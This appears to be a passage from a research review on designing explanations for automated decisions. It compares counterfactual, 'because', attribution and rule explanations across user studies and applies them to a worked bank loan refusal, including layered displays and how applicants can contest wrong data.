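Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared the two answers while keeping almost everything else the same. Their 127 participants learned to predict the decisions of an app called SafeLimit, which estimates whether someone has drunk too much to drive. It uses five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. One group read counterfactual explanations, another read plain "because" sentences, and a third learned only the decision. For our loan, the three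 messages would be:

- "With €6,000 of debt instead of €20,000, the model would have approved you."
- "The model refused you because you have €20,000 of debt."
- "The model refused you."

Participants first judged 40 cases, and after each one they saw the app's decision and their group's message. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback. Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the "because" group 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was statistically significant, at about two more correct answers in every 40. Someone guessing between "over" and "under" would get about half right.

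The groups differed much more in satisfaction and trust. On scales from 8 to 40, the counterfactual group rated its satisfaction at 27.8 and its trust at 26.2, while the "because" group gave 22.8 and 20.2. People who received no explanation fell in between, at 25.9 and 23.1, but did not differ significantly from either group. Warren and colleagues suggest that "because" sentences disappoint people by telling them little they couldn't already see in the table of inputs.

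A counterfactual explanation gives readers a number that a causal one doesn't. Someone who reads that a man would have been legal with three units instead of four learns roughly where his limit is. "Because he drank four units" only identifies the input. Any small advantage in accuracy for counterfactuals may therefore come from the extra number and have little to do with the choice between "if" and "because".

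### Categories are easier to learn than amounts

The same experiment showed a clearer difference between types of input. From the first round to the second, participants got better at cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, which have two possible values each. They did not improve on units, weight or drinking time. This pattern appeared whichever explanation they had read, so the improvement seems to come from practice with the cases.

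The number of values an input can have may matter more than whether it is an amount. Drinking time had 60 different values in the cases and weight had 36, so there were few chances to see the same value twice.

All four inputs in our loan formula are numbers. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may understand advice to move a credit score "from bad to good" more easily than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6. The bank can similarly divide debt into two categories by stating the cut-off that follows from the applicant's other figures: €6,000 or less is low enough, and anything above that is too much. Labelling a debt "high" would misreport the model, because the formula has no point at which debt becomes high. Nobody in the experiment saw amounts presented with a cut-off like this, so we can only guess whether it would help.

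### A familiar subject and an unfamiliar one

Psychologists later ran four more experiments with an adapted version of SafeLimit, with 720 participants in all. Some participants judged drivers, and the others judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical cases had the same numbers and logic as the driver cases, but body weight was relabeled as an exposure limit and units of alcohol as pH. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then judged 16 new cases. This time the explanations contained no amounts, only phrases like "few units" and "more units".

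In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" sentences but predicted no better with them. Accuracy depended far more on the subject, with people right 66% of the time about drivers and 56% about chemicals. Guessing would give 50% for either. Without the amounts, the counterfactuals lost their small lead in accuracy, which fits the idea that the extra number had helped, although their lead over "because" sentences had never been significant.

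In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that each case was their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The researchers had excluded anyone with very strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. This time, people matched the app's decisions more often overall after reading counterfactuals. Counterfactuals helped more when the outcome was good, but "because" sentences helped more when it was bad, as when the person was over the limit.

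In both cases, the better sentence mentioned the bad outcome ("was over the limit because..." or "would have been over the limit if..."). A refusal is a bad outcome, so this result favours "because" for our applicant. For a customer with the average approved applicant's figures, it favours a counterfactual such as "The model would have refused you if your debt had been above €29,000", which is useful to know before borrowing more. The pattern came from a further check on how consistent the cases were, and each wording had done better in some of them, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

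In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less put people over the limit. People who judged drivers then agreed with the app only 42% or 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while those who judged chemicals agreed 52% or 53% of the time. The people judging drivers had evidently predicted what a correct app would decide, even though they had just seen 16 examples of this app's reversed decisions. Counterfactuals and "because" sentences made no difference.

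When people predict a model well on a familiar subject, their prior knowledge is part of the reason. An applicant who correctly predicts that more debt will mean a refusal may have learned nothing from the interface.

### Attributions and rules against counterfactuals

Another experiment, with 280 people recruited online, tested fuller why answers than a "because" sentence that names one input. Half the participants judged people's risk of obesity, and half judged defendants' risk of reoffending. Each participant estimated the risk for four people, then saw a model's prediction with an attribution from LIME, a rule from Anchors, a counterfactual or no explanation. The researchers asked participants to select the inputs the model had used, and scored how many of the selected inputs appeared in the explanation.

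In the obesity task, the median score was 0.9 for people who saw rules, above 0.5 for those who saw attributions, and about 0.3 for those who saw counterfactuals, roughly the same as for people who saw no explanation. Much of this gap between counterfactuals and the other explanations comes from how answers were scored. People generally found the inputs the counterfactual mentioned, but then added others they thought must matter.

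On the loan formula, selecting inputs that the explanation doesn't mention would be correct. Suppose a participant reads a counterfactual that mentions only debt, then selects all four inputs. All four do count in the model, but the participant would score 0.25. The same selections would score 0.75 after the rule about debt, income and years in the job, and 1 after a full attribution. The experiment therefore shows that a counterfactual is a poor way to tell people which inputs counted, but not that people misunderstood the counterfactual.

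In the obesity task, participants also felt they understood the model better while reading rules. But how well they thought they understood it did not correlate with their scores, and a questionnaire at the end showed no difference between explanation types.

Participants' comments don't settle which type of explanation to show first. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study in which people judged loan applications, 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, 11 said much the same about similar past cases, and 8 found attributions helpful. One participant wrote that the explanation made it easy to decide, but that they weren't sure it was reliable.

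### Single values and ranges

Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Participants saw SHAP attributions, a counterfactual with single values, an interval counterfactual with a range for each input, or no explanation. For the first 20 houses, they saw the model's predicted price and any explanation before making their own estimate. For the next 20, they saw neither and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. For the last 30, they chose between the model's estimate and their own, knowing that smaller errors improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

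With the first 20 houses, only people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than people without explanations. Compared with no explanation, the error on the researchers' standardised scale was 0.16 lower with ranges, 0.12 lower with single values and 0.10 lower with attributions. The improvement with single values narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so the fact that only ranges passed it is weak evidence that they are better than single values. The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior.

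No explanation made people better at predicting the model's output. Explanation seems to have helped them use a prediction they could see, without teaching them what the model would predict for the next house.

People who had seen ranges also chose the model's estimate more often than people without explanations, but only when they could see all ten inputs. When the researchers hid three inputs, the groups did not differ. Following the model generally helped in this experiment, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. The researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the results don't show whether ranges would also lead a loan officer to accept a bad score.

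A 2024 experiment about automated decisions provides better evidence for showing ranges rather than single values. People given a region of counterfactuals understood more than people given a single point, felt that they understood more, and were more confident in their answers. This supports showing the refused applicant "€6,000 or less" instead of "€6,000", a change that has no downside for the bank.

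### When software does something unexpected

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) tested explanations of surprising events, whereas participants in the house-price study had not been expecting a different price. The researchers showed 17 people six scenes in which automated devices in a home or office did something puzzling, such as leaving a speaker on or a door locked. After each scene, participants ranked a "because" explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation.

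Neither type of explanation was a clear favourite. Participants ranked "because" explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also ranked them last more often. They preferred "because" explanations when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing, especially if the counterfactual included an action they could take. People who had said beforehand that they liked solutions or short explanations tended to choose counterfactuals, while those who liked reasons or longer explanations tended to choose "because".

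Afterwards, participants rated the wording of the "because" explanations at 4.24 on average and that of the counterfactuals at 2.94. They rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher than that of the "because" explanations, at 3.65 to 3.53. Some of the counterfactuals were needlessly hard to read. In one, the door "would be open if it was not before 8:30 a.m.", while the matching "because" explanation was that the door was locked because it was before 8:30.

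Trapp and colleagues measured preferences and did not test whether anyone understood the devices better. They also recruited all 17 participants through personal contacts. "Because" did particularly well in the first two scenes, so part of its advantage may be that participants were not yet used to counterfactual wording.

### Trying again after a refusal

Three more experiments come closest to our applicant's situation because they measured how well people did when they applied again. The first compared counterfactuals with reason codes, simple lists of the inputs that counted in the decision. People were about equally successful with either. But when circumstances unknown to the system strongly affected what people should do next, those with reason codes ended up better off.

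This is probably because a list of reasons leaves people free to work out their own plan. If the bank tells the applicant only that a debt of €6,000 would have been enough, she may struggle to repay €14,000 when getting a raise would have been easier. The second experiment replaced the reason codes with fuller feature attributions, which brought no improvement. In the third, people who saw several counterfactuals were more successful at reapplying than people with reason codes. An interface that leads with a why-not answer should therefore offer several alternatives.

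### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. People who have to name the inputs a model used do best with a rule or an attribution, which lists them. People who have to get a different result do well with several counterfactuals, which tell them how. People who have to predict new cases need a general idea of the model, and a sentence about one case gives them only a small part of that. This would explain why the differences were so small with SafeLimit and why nobody improved at predicting house prices.

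The experiments also differ in whether participants expected a different output. In the house-price study, each counterfactual described what would have made the model's figure 50,000 lower, which no participant had any reason to wonder about. With SafeLimit, participants made a prediction before they saw the explanation, so some of them had just been proved wrong, but the published averages combine them with those who had been right. A refused applicant has nearly always hoped for an approval, so experiments on people with no such hope probably underestimate how useful a why-not answer would be to her, although none of them measured by how much.

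Familiarity with a subject can completely hide the effect of an explanation. In the first of the four follow-up experiments, people scored ten percentage points lower on chemicals than on drivers, while the choice between "if" and "because" made no measurable difference. Lending is somewhere between the two in familiarity, since most applicants could guess that missed payments count against them, but fewer would guess that changing jobs does.

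Wording matters too, and researchers often change it along with the type of explanation. Compare these two true sentences about the refused applicant:

- "The model would not have refused you if your debt had not been more than €6,000."
- "With a debt of €6,000 or less, the model would have approved you."

Both sentences are counterfactuals with the same content, but the first is harder to understand because it has two negations. If an experiment compared the first sentence with a plain "because" explanation, a better result for "because" would be little evidence of which type of answer is better. The SafeLimit wordings had a related problem, since only one gave the reader an extra number.

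Finally, which explanation does best depends on what researchers measure. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people shown counterfactuals were 2.2 percentage points more accurate than people shown "because" sentences, a difference that could easily be chance. Counterfactuals also scored about five or six points higher on the satisfaction and trust scales, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. A team that asked only which explanation people liked would be very confident in choosing counterfactuals, while a team that tested people on which inputs the model used would be just as confident in choosing rules.

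### A rule for the first answer

The evidence supports starting with a why answer unless the person wanted a different output and could realistically change something to get it. In that case, the interface should start with a why-not answer that offers several alternatives. Some parts of this rule have much stronger support than others.

| Situation | Show first | Main evidence | How strong it is |
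|---|---|---|---|
| A loan officer opens an application with no result in mind | Why | The 2009 experiments, and the better scores of rules and attributions at conveying which inputs counted | Moderate, because the subjects were not loans and one of the scores favoured longer lists |
| The applicant suspects that an entry is wrong | Why, with every input | A counterfactual leaves out inputs that it does not change | Strong, because this follows from what the explanation contains |
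| The person has very little time | Why, in one sentence | Preferences in the study by Trapp and colleagues | Weak, with 17 people and no test of understanding |
| The applicant wanted an approval and could change something | Why not, with several alternatives | More successful reapplications, Miller's argument about foils, and preferences when people could act | Moderate for offering several alternatives, weak for putting them first |
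| The applicant wanted an approval but can change nothing soon | Why | Counterfactuals were less popular when people could not act on them | Weak |

There is also evidence against the fourth row. People made better decisions of their own about bad outcomes after reading "because", and a refusal is a bad outcome. The reapplication experiments seem a better guide here, though, because their participants had to decide what to do next, as a refused applicant does. A bank that is unsure could reasonably test both versions on past applicants.

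No row is based on an experiment that changed only the order of two answers on the same screen. Most of the studies gave each person one type of explanation, and Trapp and colleagues gave participants both at once. The order may matter, since Xuan and colleagues found that people who saw several explanations tended to pick a favourite and interpret the others as agreeing with it. But the differences between explanation types are mostly small, so putting the second answer directly below the first is probably more important than getting the order right.

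For the loan officer, the screen could start like this:

"This score is 2.3 points lower than the average applicant's. Debt accounts for 0.8 points of the difference, time in the current job for 0.6, income for 0.5 and missed payments for 0.4."

The applicant could see this first:

"The model refused your application. If your other figures had been the same, any one of these would have led to an approval: a debt of €6,000 or less, an income of €68,000 or more, or at least nine years in your current job."

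Her missed payment does not appear in that message because removing it alone would not have been enough. The interface should show the "why" answer next, without a click, so she sees the missed payment and can object if she never missed one.

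## Deciding how much to show and in what form

The first message to the applicant lists three changes that would have led to an approval, with the reasons for the refusal directly below. The bank could stop there, or it could add the formula, the model's error rate and a description of its data. Research on everyday explanations suggests showing less, but in an influential experiment with a music recommender, people who got more information understood the system better.

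### One or two causes, or all of them

According to Miller's survey, people rarely give or expect every cause of an event, and instead pick one or two from a very large number. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) draws on this to argue for counterfactual explanations, which name fewer inputs than attributions and so give people less to take in. But someone has to choose which inputs to name, and if a bank tells a loan applicant only about her debt, she won't know that her missed payment counted too.

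In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish two ways a simple explanation can fall short. Soundness is how accurately an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it describes. "The model refuses anyone who owes more than €15,000" is unsound, because the model would approve our applicant with her present debt if she earned €68,000. "Compared with the average applicant we approved, your debt lowered your score by 1.0 points" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the other three inputs.

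### The music recommender experiment

To test the two separately, Kulesza and his co-authors built a program that recommended songs. Each participant named five musicians, and the program searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 people with the most similar taste. It collected other artists those people played, then used 100 decision trees to predict which of these artists' songs the participant would like, based on features such as loudness and tempo.

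Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight songs recommended by a program. They had explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. The researchers made explanations less sound by replacing the 100 trees with a simpler model that imitated them, and less complete by leaving information out. Everyone got a full list of the song features the program could use.

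| Condition | Why this song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty of the prediction | Overview of the whole process | How well people understood the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes | Best, with three of the top four scores |
| Complete but less sound | One test on one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes | Second best on average |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No | Among the worst |
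| Medium on both | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No | Mostly among the lowest scores |

People in the two more complete conditions made more correct statements about song features (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3) and fewer incorrect ones (4.6, compared with 6.3). They also thought the explanations were more worth the effort. The researchers had expected the medium condition to do best and the fullest explanation to overwhelm people.

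Showing the program's certainty seemed to add little, since only two people mentioned it, once each. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. Oversimplifying was also a problem, because the three lowest trust ratings all came from people who saw a single test on one feature. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in the explanation.

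Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the list of features several times before asking whether the program considered the lyrics. A list on a separate sheet was evidently not enough, so the bank should write "The model uses only these four figures" beside the figures.

With four or five people in each condition and no statistical tests, these results are suggestive at best. The scoring also worked against the simpler explanations. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones, and they marked people wrong for saying that the program followed a single path through a decision tree, which is roughly what people in the medium condition had read. The study also differed from ordinary home use because a researcher asked participants about every recommendation.

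The experiment conflicts with Miller less than it seems to. Miller describes how people explain a single event, while the participants were learning how a system worked from eight recommendations. The applicant's situation is closer to the one Miller describes, while a loan officer, who sees the same model's scores every day, is closer to the participants. This is a reason to give the officer a fuller explanation, at least during training.

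If users don't think a full explanation is worth reading, Kulesza and colleagues suggest making it less sound (less true to the model) but keeping it complete. That may be acceptable for song recommendations, but a loan applicant who gets a false reason could spend years fixing the wrong thing. The bank should instead shorten its explanation by leaving things out, and make the omitted details easy to find.

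### A short answer first, and more on request

An interface can present an explanation in layers, starting with a short answer and adding detail at each step. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites one study in which people benefited from simplified feedback at the start, and another suggesting that a general explanation before the detailed ones helps people understand the model more accurately. Kulesza and his co-authors also propose layers, with examples first and the overview on request.

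Many people never open an explanation they have to ask for. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied a tutoring program whose hints came with a six-page explanation of why and how the program had chosen them. They recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thought. When the explanation was behind a button, 7 of 16 students opened it and only 3 went past the first page. When the first page opened together with the hint, 14 of 20 went past it, and this group also learned more.

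The second group also got a message encouraging them to stay if they closed the explanation within 27 seconds, so showing the first page may not account for the whole difference. Their interest also faded, as they looked at the first page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds with the first few hints but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth hint on. This decline matters more for the loan officer than for the applicant, who gets only one refusal.

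Clicks are also a poor measure of what people want to know. In an earlier study of the same program, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), students opened the pages on why they got a hint far more than the pages on how the program chose it. But the researchers warn that the "how" pages were harder to reach.

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, had 89 people imagine they were patients whose risk of heart disease a model had predicted. After a short explanation, participants had to pick three of six follow-up questions, and could then pick more. They picked a fourth in only 5% of cases. They reported less need for further information after the third answer than after the first two. Three answers may have been enough for them, or they may have wanted to finish the survey.

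"How to get another output" ranked first or second among the follow-up questions, whatever the person's goal. Otherwise, people who wanted to understand the prediction often asked which facts the model had not used, while those who wanted to change it asked what would happen if one fact were different. The bank can therefore offer a few questions as links instead of a single "more" button.

Deciding what goes in which layer is hard because difficulty is a poor guide to importance. *Better Together?* (2024) put the material that is harder for novices in levels 2 and 3, but some participants said that the information most critical to them was in level 3.

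Layers can also contradict each other. *Incremental XAI* (2024) proposes that a simple explanation should carry over into the detailed one, so people can build on what they have learned. If the bank used a different baseline in each layer, debt would cost the applicant 1.0 points in the short version and 2.0 in the long one, and she would reasonably think one of them was wrong.

### When a longer answer is worth it

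In another experiment, Maruf and colleagues compared explanations of about 29 words with explanations of about 60. The short ones listed the facts that had led to a prediction. The long ones also included what a person might have expected and why the model predicted something else. In one example, a nursery gave priority to a child whose current childcare was good. Among children with good childcare, 54% go on the waiting list and 11% get priority. The long explanation gave these figures and attributed the priority to the parents' difficult jobs and the child's average health.

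The 83 participants mostly preferred the long explanations, by 112 choices to 45 for the nursery predictions and 117 to 78 for predictions about whether phone customers would leave. But for the phone customers, participants preferred the long explanations only when the prediction differed from what they had expected. For the nursery, they found more irrelevant or misleading material in the long explanations when the prediction matched their own guess.

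The experiment changed length and content together, so it doesn't show that people like explanations for their length alone. It does suggest that surprised readers will accept more text. Most refused applicants are surprised, so they can get a longer explanation, while approved applicants can get one sentence.

Knowledge of the software seems to matter less. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025), a survey of 58 people, found no link between how well people knew an app and how much detail they wanted. A user's role may be a better guide. Bahel and colleagues cite a study of a system for managing a speech impairment in which patients preferred less detail and clinicians preferred more.

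### Sentences, tables and charts

*Explanation User Interfaces*, a 2025 research review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, notes that an explanation can use text, pictures or both, and occasionally sound or objects that people handle. It also stresses adapting explanations to different people because there is no typical user. But preferences are hard to predict. In the 2025 app survey, people preferred short text. In an experiment with song recommendations that Bahel and her co-authors describe, people with little musical expertise preferred text alone, while people less open to new experiences preferred text with graphs. A bank doesn't know these traits of its applicants, so a sentence followed by a small table or chart is a sensible default.

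Details of the layout probably matter more. In *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Meza Martínez (2023) redesigned four kinds of explanation for loan decisions over three rounds. He showed Anchors rules and counterfactuals as tables, and LIME and SHAP attributions as bar charts. In two online tests, with 235 and 252 people, the four did not differ significantly in how much people trusted them or how well people felt they understood. He then tracked the eye movements of 19 people, nearly all students, and interviewed participants afterwards.

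The counterfactuals were in a separate table from the applicant's own data, and people kept looking back and forth between the two, so the interface should put the current and changed values side by side. People also looked at the last of three counterfactuals much less than at the first two, and Meza Martínez suggests showing only two. Those counterfactuals often changed several inputs each, so three single changes in one sentence may still be manageable. The most realistic change should come first.

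Six participants thought a short list of rules covered everything the system considered. Two of them thought this made the system easy to exploit, because an applicant who met the listed conditions could apparently lose their job and still get the loan. Xuan and colleagues found the same mistake with other explanations, and the remedy is to state that the system also considered other inputs.

With the bar charts, people wanted to see every input, not only the five with the largest effects. Five people found the SHAP chart confusing at first but very useful once they understood it. In an early version, the bars that favoured approval changed sides depending on the decision. This made applications hard to compare, so Meza Martínez kept those bars on the same side.

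### Numbers or words

At first, his explanations described each application as "somewhat likely" or "very likely" to be approved or rejected. Participants found this confusing, so he instead described the system's certainty as moderate or high. Four people also said that the percentages in the LIME chart meant little to them, because the chart did not show what the percentages added up to or how close the decision had been.

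Maruf and colleagues pair words with numbers, for example "almost certain" followed by "close to 100%". The bank can do the same by writing "1.4 points too low for an approval" instead of a score of −1.4, which the applicant can't interpret on its own. It can also show the average approved applicant's figures next to hers for comparison.

### Fixed text or controls

Lim and colleagues recommend letting people enter values and see what the model would do, because they know of no attribution that helps people predict or control a model's output. Maruf and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people understood a simple model better when they could change its inputs than when they saw a fixed display. But in Bove's study of car insurance, controls like these made people more satisfied without improving their understanding.

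Controls are most useful to an applicant who wants to check a plan, since no fixed list could cover every combination of changes. With controls alone, someone who only wants to know why the bank refused her would have to work out the answer by trial and error. The bank should therefore offer controls below the written answer and never in place of it.

### What before why

Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Why to What?*, recorded 20 people explaining the board game Quarto!, without the game in front of them, to someone who had never played it. The researchers counted 605 passages about the game's parts and rules (the "what") and 273 about the purpose, strategy and appeal of those parts (the "why"). Most explainers began with the pieces, the board and the rules, and turned to strategy later.

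When interviewed about how they began explaining a game, explainers gave 28 reasons for starting with its parts, and 26 of these came from their own plan. For instance, they thought the listener had to know the pieces before the goal would make sense. About half their reasons for moving on to the "why" were things the listener wanted or needed to know. One listener could not see the point of a rule that makes players choose each other's pieces, so the explainer had to justify it by explaining the strategy.

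This shows what explainers find natural, but nobody tested whether listeners would have learned more from another order. The order still suits a loan officer who is new to the model and must know the four inputs and the approval line before an attribution makes sense. The applicant already knows what a loan is and roughly what she earns, so "The model refused your application" is a sufficient "what" for her, as long as the figures the bank used appear soon afterwards.

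### Three versions for the refused applicant

The applicant first sees the shortest version, which would fit in a text message. It reports the refusal and the three changes that would each have been enough to reverse it: a debt of €6,000 or less, an income of €68,000 or more, or at least nine years in the job.

It leaves out the missed payment, so she can't spot an error there. It also leaves out combinations of smaller changes, so someone who can't manage any of the three may give up.

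A short panel repeats that message and continues:

> Your score was 1.4 points too low for approval. The model uses only the four figures below. The last column shows how each one affected your score compared with the average approved applicant.
>
> | | You | Average approved applicant | Effect on your score |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Debt | €20,000 | €10,000 | −1.0 |
> | Income | €40,000 | €58,000 | −0.9 |
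> | Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
> | Years in current job | 2 | 5 | −0.6 |
>
> These effects do not show what you would need to change. You can tell us if a figure is wrong.

This display should be the default because it shows the missed payment without a click. However, it leaves out how often the model is wrong, so a reader could treat the score as a reliable prediction of whether the applicant would repay. An applicant who was on parental leave can see that the model has no input for leave, but the display doesn't show that her score may be less reliable as a result.

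The full page starts with the panel and adds the following (the repayment figure is invented, like the others):

> **How the score works.** Each €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.10 points and each missed payment by 0.80. Each €1,000 of income raises it by 0.05 and each year in your current job by 0.20. Your debt is €10,000 above the average approved applicant's, so it lowers your score by 1.0 points compared with theirs. The model approves scores of 0 or more.
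>
> **Smaller changes can add up.** An income of €48,000, a debt of €14,000 and four years in your job would together have led to an approval.
>
> **Trying other figures.** You can enter all four figures as you expect them to be when you next apply. The result is for the current model, which may change before then.
>
> **Missing information.** The model has no information about parental leave, illness, savings or the reason for a missed payment.
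>
> **How reliable the model is.** Of every 100 applicants we approved, 6 did not repay their loan. We do not know how many of the people we refused would have repaid.
>
> **Where the formula comes from.** A computer program calculated it from our past loans. It reflects what went along with repayment, which may not be what causes people to repay.
>
> **If you disagree.** You can ask our lending department to look at your application again.

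Even this page leaves out whether the model works equally well for different groups and why the bank uses a model at all. A reader could take so much detail as a sign that the bank has hidden nothing. The page also makes the model easier to game.

If the bank used several hundred decision trees instead of the formula, it would do better to drop the first added paragraph and rely on the boxes for trying other figures, which run the actual model.

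## Helping someone challenge a decision

The sample screens so far assume that the bank has the applicant's figures right. Suppose it has two of them wrong. She owes €12,000, not €20,000, because the bank never recorded her latest repayments, and she has never missed a payment. With the correct figures, her score is

2.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0 − 1.0 = 0.2

and the bank should have approved her.

In its short message, the bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been €6,000 or less. She knows she owes €12,000, so the refusal looks right to her, and she may start paying off debt she didn't need to pay off to get this loan. The message describes the model accurately, but if the screen also shows "Debt: €20,000. Missed payments: 1", she can see that both entries are wrong.

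### Changing the last decision or the next one

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate recourse, which helps a person get a better decision in future, from contesting, which tries to change a decision already made. They define contestability as giving a person information to use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it reviewed, corrected or run again. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, not prove the decision wrong, because that possibility should trigger a review.

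Recourse assumes that the applicant accepts the refusal, trusts the explanation and looks for a way to qualify. An applicant who contests a refusal suspects a mistake, and the bank may not want her to find it because it could lose customers' trust or face a legal claim. She has to find the mistake herself, while the bank and its developers are responsible for showing that the model is reliable overall.

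Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from justification, which concerns whether the bank should use the model at all. Other researchers include justification in contestability. The narrower definition is useful for designing a screen, because an applicant can accept credit scoring in general and still dispute her own score.

The definition also assumes that the model alone makes the decision. If a loan officer can overrule the score, the applicant needs to know how the officer used it, because an officer can misuse a sound score or compensate for a flawed one.

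### Three grounds for a challenge

Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. His discrimination complaint depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result. But he would also have to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it didn't matter for the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none. A counterfactual like "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to support a complaint.

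Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. Someone who tested race and gender separately would miss this. Testing every combination takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics with two values each, and 31 for five.

Our loan formula has no input for race or gender, so nobody can run these tests on it. The formula could still discriminate, because a permitted input can stand in for a forbidden one, as postcodes can for race in segregated cities. Years in the current job might likewise stand in for parenthood when parents have changed employers after a period of leave. Checking for this would require comparing results across many applicants, and Huang and Grote classify that kind of evidence under justification. Their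 narrow definition therefore leaves out evidence our applicant might need, and the bank should make it available to her.

An explanation can show that a model relied on a pattern that doesn't fit the person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with thalassaemia tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%.

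The counterfactual helps him only because he knows about iron, fatigue and his own illness. Our applicant might be in a similar position if she had left her previous employer after ten years for a permanent post in the civil service. She can tell from "With nine years in your current job, the model would have approved you" that her two years counted against her. She can then argue that a short time in a job usually suggests insecure work, but not in her case. A person has to consider this argument because the model can't take it into account.

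**Wrong data.** Huang and Grote's third example is close to ours. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has her debt as too high for her income, perhaps through a clerical error or an outdated record. A counterfactual shows her the error only if it names a limit that she already meets. For our applicant, most of them don't:

| Counterfactual | Does she already meet it? |
|---|---|
| A debt of €6,000 or less | No, she owes €12,000 |
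| An income of €68,000 or more | No, she earns €40,000 |
| At least nine years in her job | No, she has two |
| A debt of €14,000 or less and no missed payments | Yes |

She would learn that something was wrong only from the last one, and a search limited to changes she can make would leave it out. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler check of asking people whether the bank's record is correct and up to date.

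### Why one counterfactual can't do both jobs

According to Huang and Grote, the inputs that matter for recourse and for contesting a decision hardly overlap. Recourse advice has to be about things a person can change, such as savings or qualifications, while a discrimination complaint is usually about things they can't easily change, such as race, gender or age.

They imagine an employer who would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the program's measure of distance, but they argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the fact that he would have been hired if he were white. Whether race affected the decision doesn't depend on how the program measures distance, which is a disputable choice.

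This argument is strongest for discrimination. An applicant's debt may be recorded wrongly and also be something she can pay off. Her years in a job may be a target for next time and also a poor sign of how secure her work is. She needs different information about these inputs depending on whether she wants to plan or contest. The figure that would be enough helps her plan, but to contest the decision she needs the figure the bank used, where it came from and when the bank recorded it. She needs these details for every input, including the ones a recourse search holds fixed.

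### When the company chooses the explanation

Because many counterfactuals are true at once, a company can show the ones that suit it. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". Our bank could tell the applicant only that nine years in her job would have been enough. This is true, but it would leave her waiting seven years without telling her about either wrong figure.

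With feature attributions, the bank can also leave out the missed payment by listing only the two main reasons. The missed payment is not one of them, whether the baseline is the average applicant or the average approved applicant.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that companies give whichever explanation best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that an unlawful reason may not be the main one. If changing only the person's race would have changed the result, that should be enough for a complaint, even if income mattered more.

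They are right, but their argument rests on companies' incentives, and they give no figures on how often companies select explanations this way. A bank can remove much of the temptation by committing in advance to use the same baseline for everyone and list every input. If there are several hundred inputs, the full list could be a separate document that the applicant can download.

### Several queries, with someone to help

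Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves. The person could query the model a limited number of times, so Behm could ask what would have happened if his test result had been better, and then if he were of another race. This makes it harder for the company to pick only convenient answers. It also draws on things only the person knows, such as what is in his old job reports.

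But people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about a headache, where the patient knows his own life but not which part of it explains the pain. They suggest a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge who helps choose the queries and interpret the results. A short document describing the model could help too, especially if it listed the inputs that usually matter most.

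For our applicant, the choice of queries decides whether she finds out anything useful:

| What she enters | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of €12,000, one missed payment | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Debt of €20,000, no missed payments | −0.6 | Refuse |
| Debt of €12,000, no missed payments | 0.2 | Approve |

If she tests her two corrections one at a time, as a careful person might, she will conclude that neither matters. A case worker would tell her to enter all her correct figures first, and the interface can give the same advice in a sentence.

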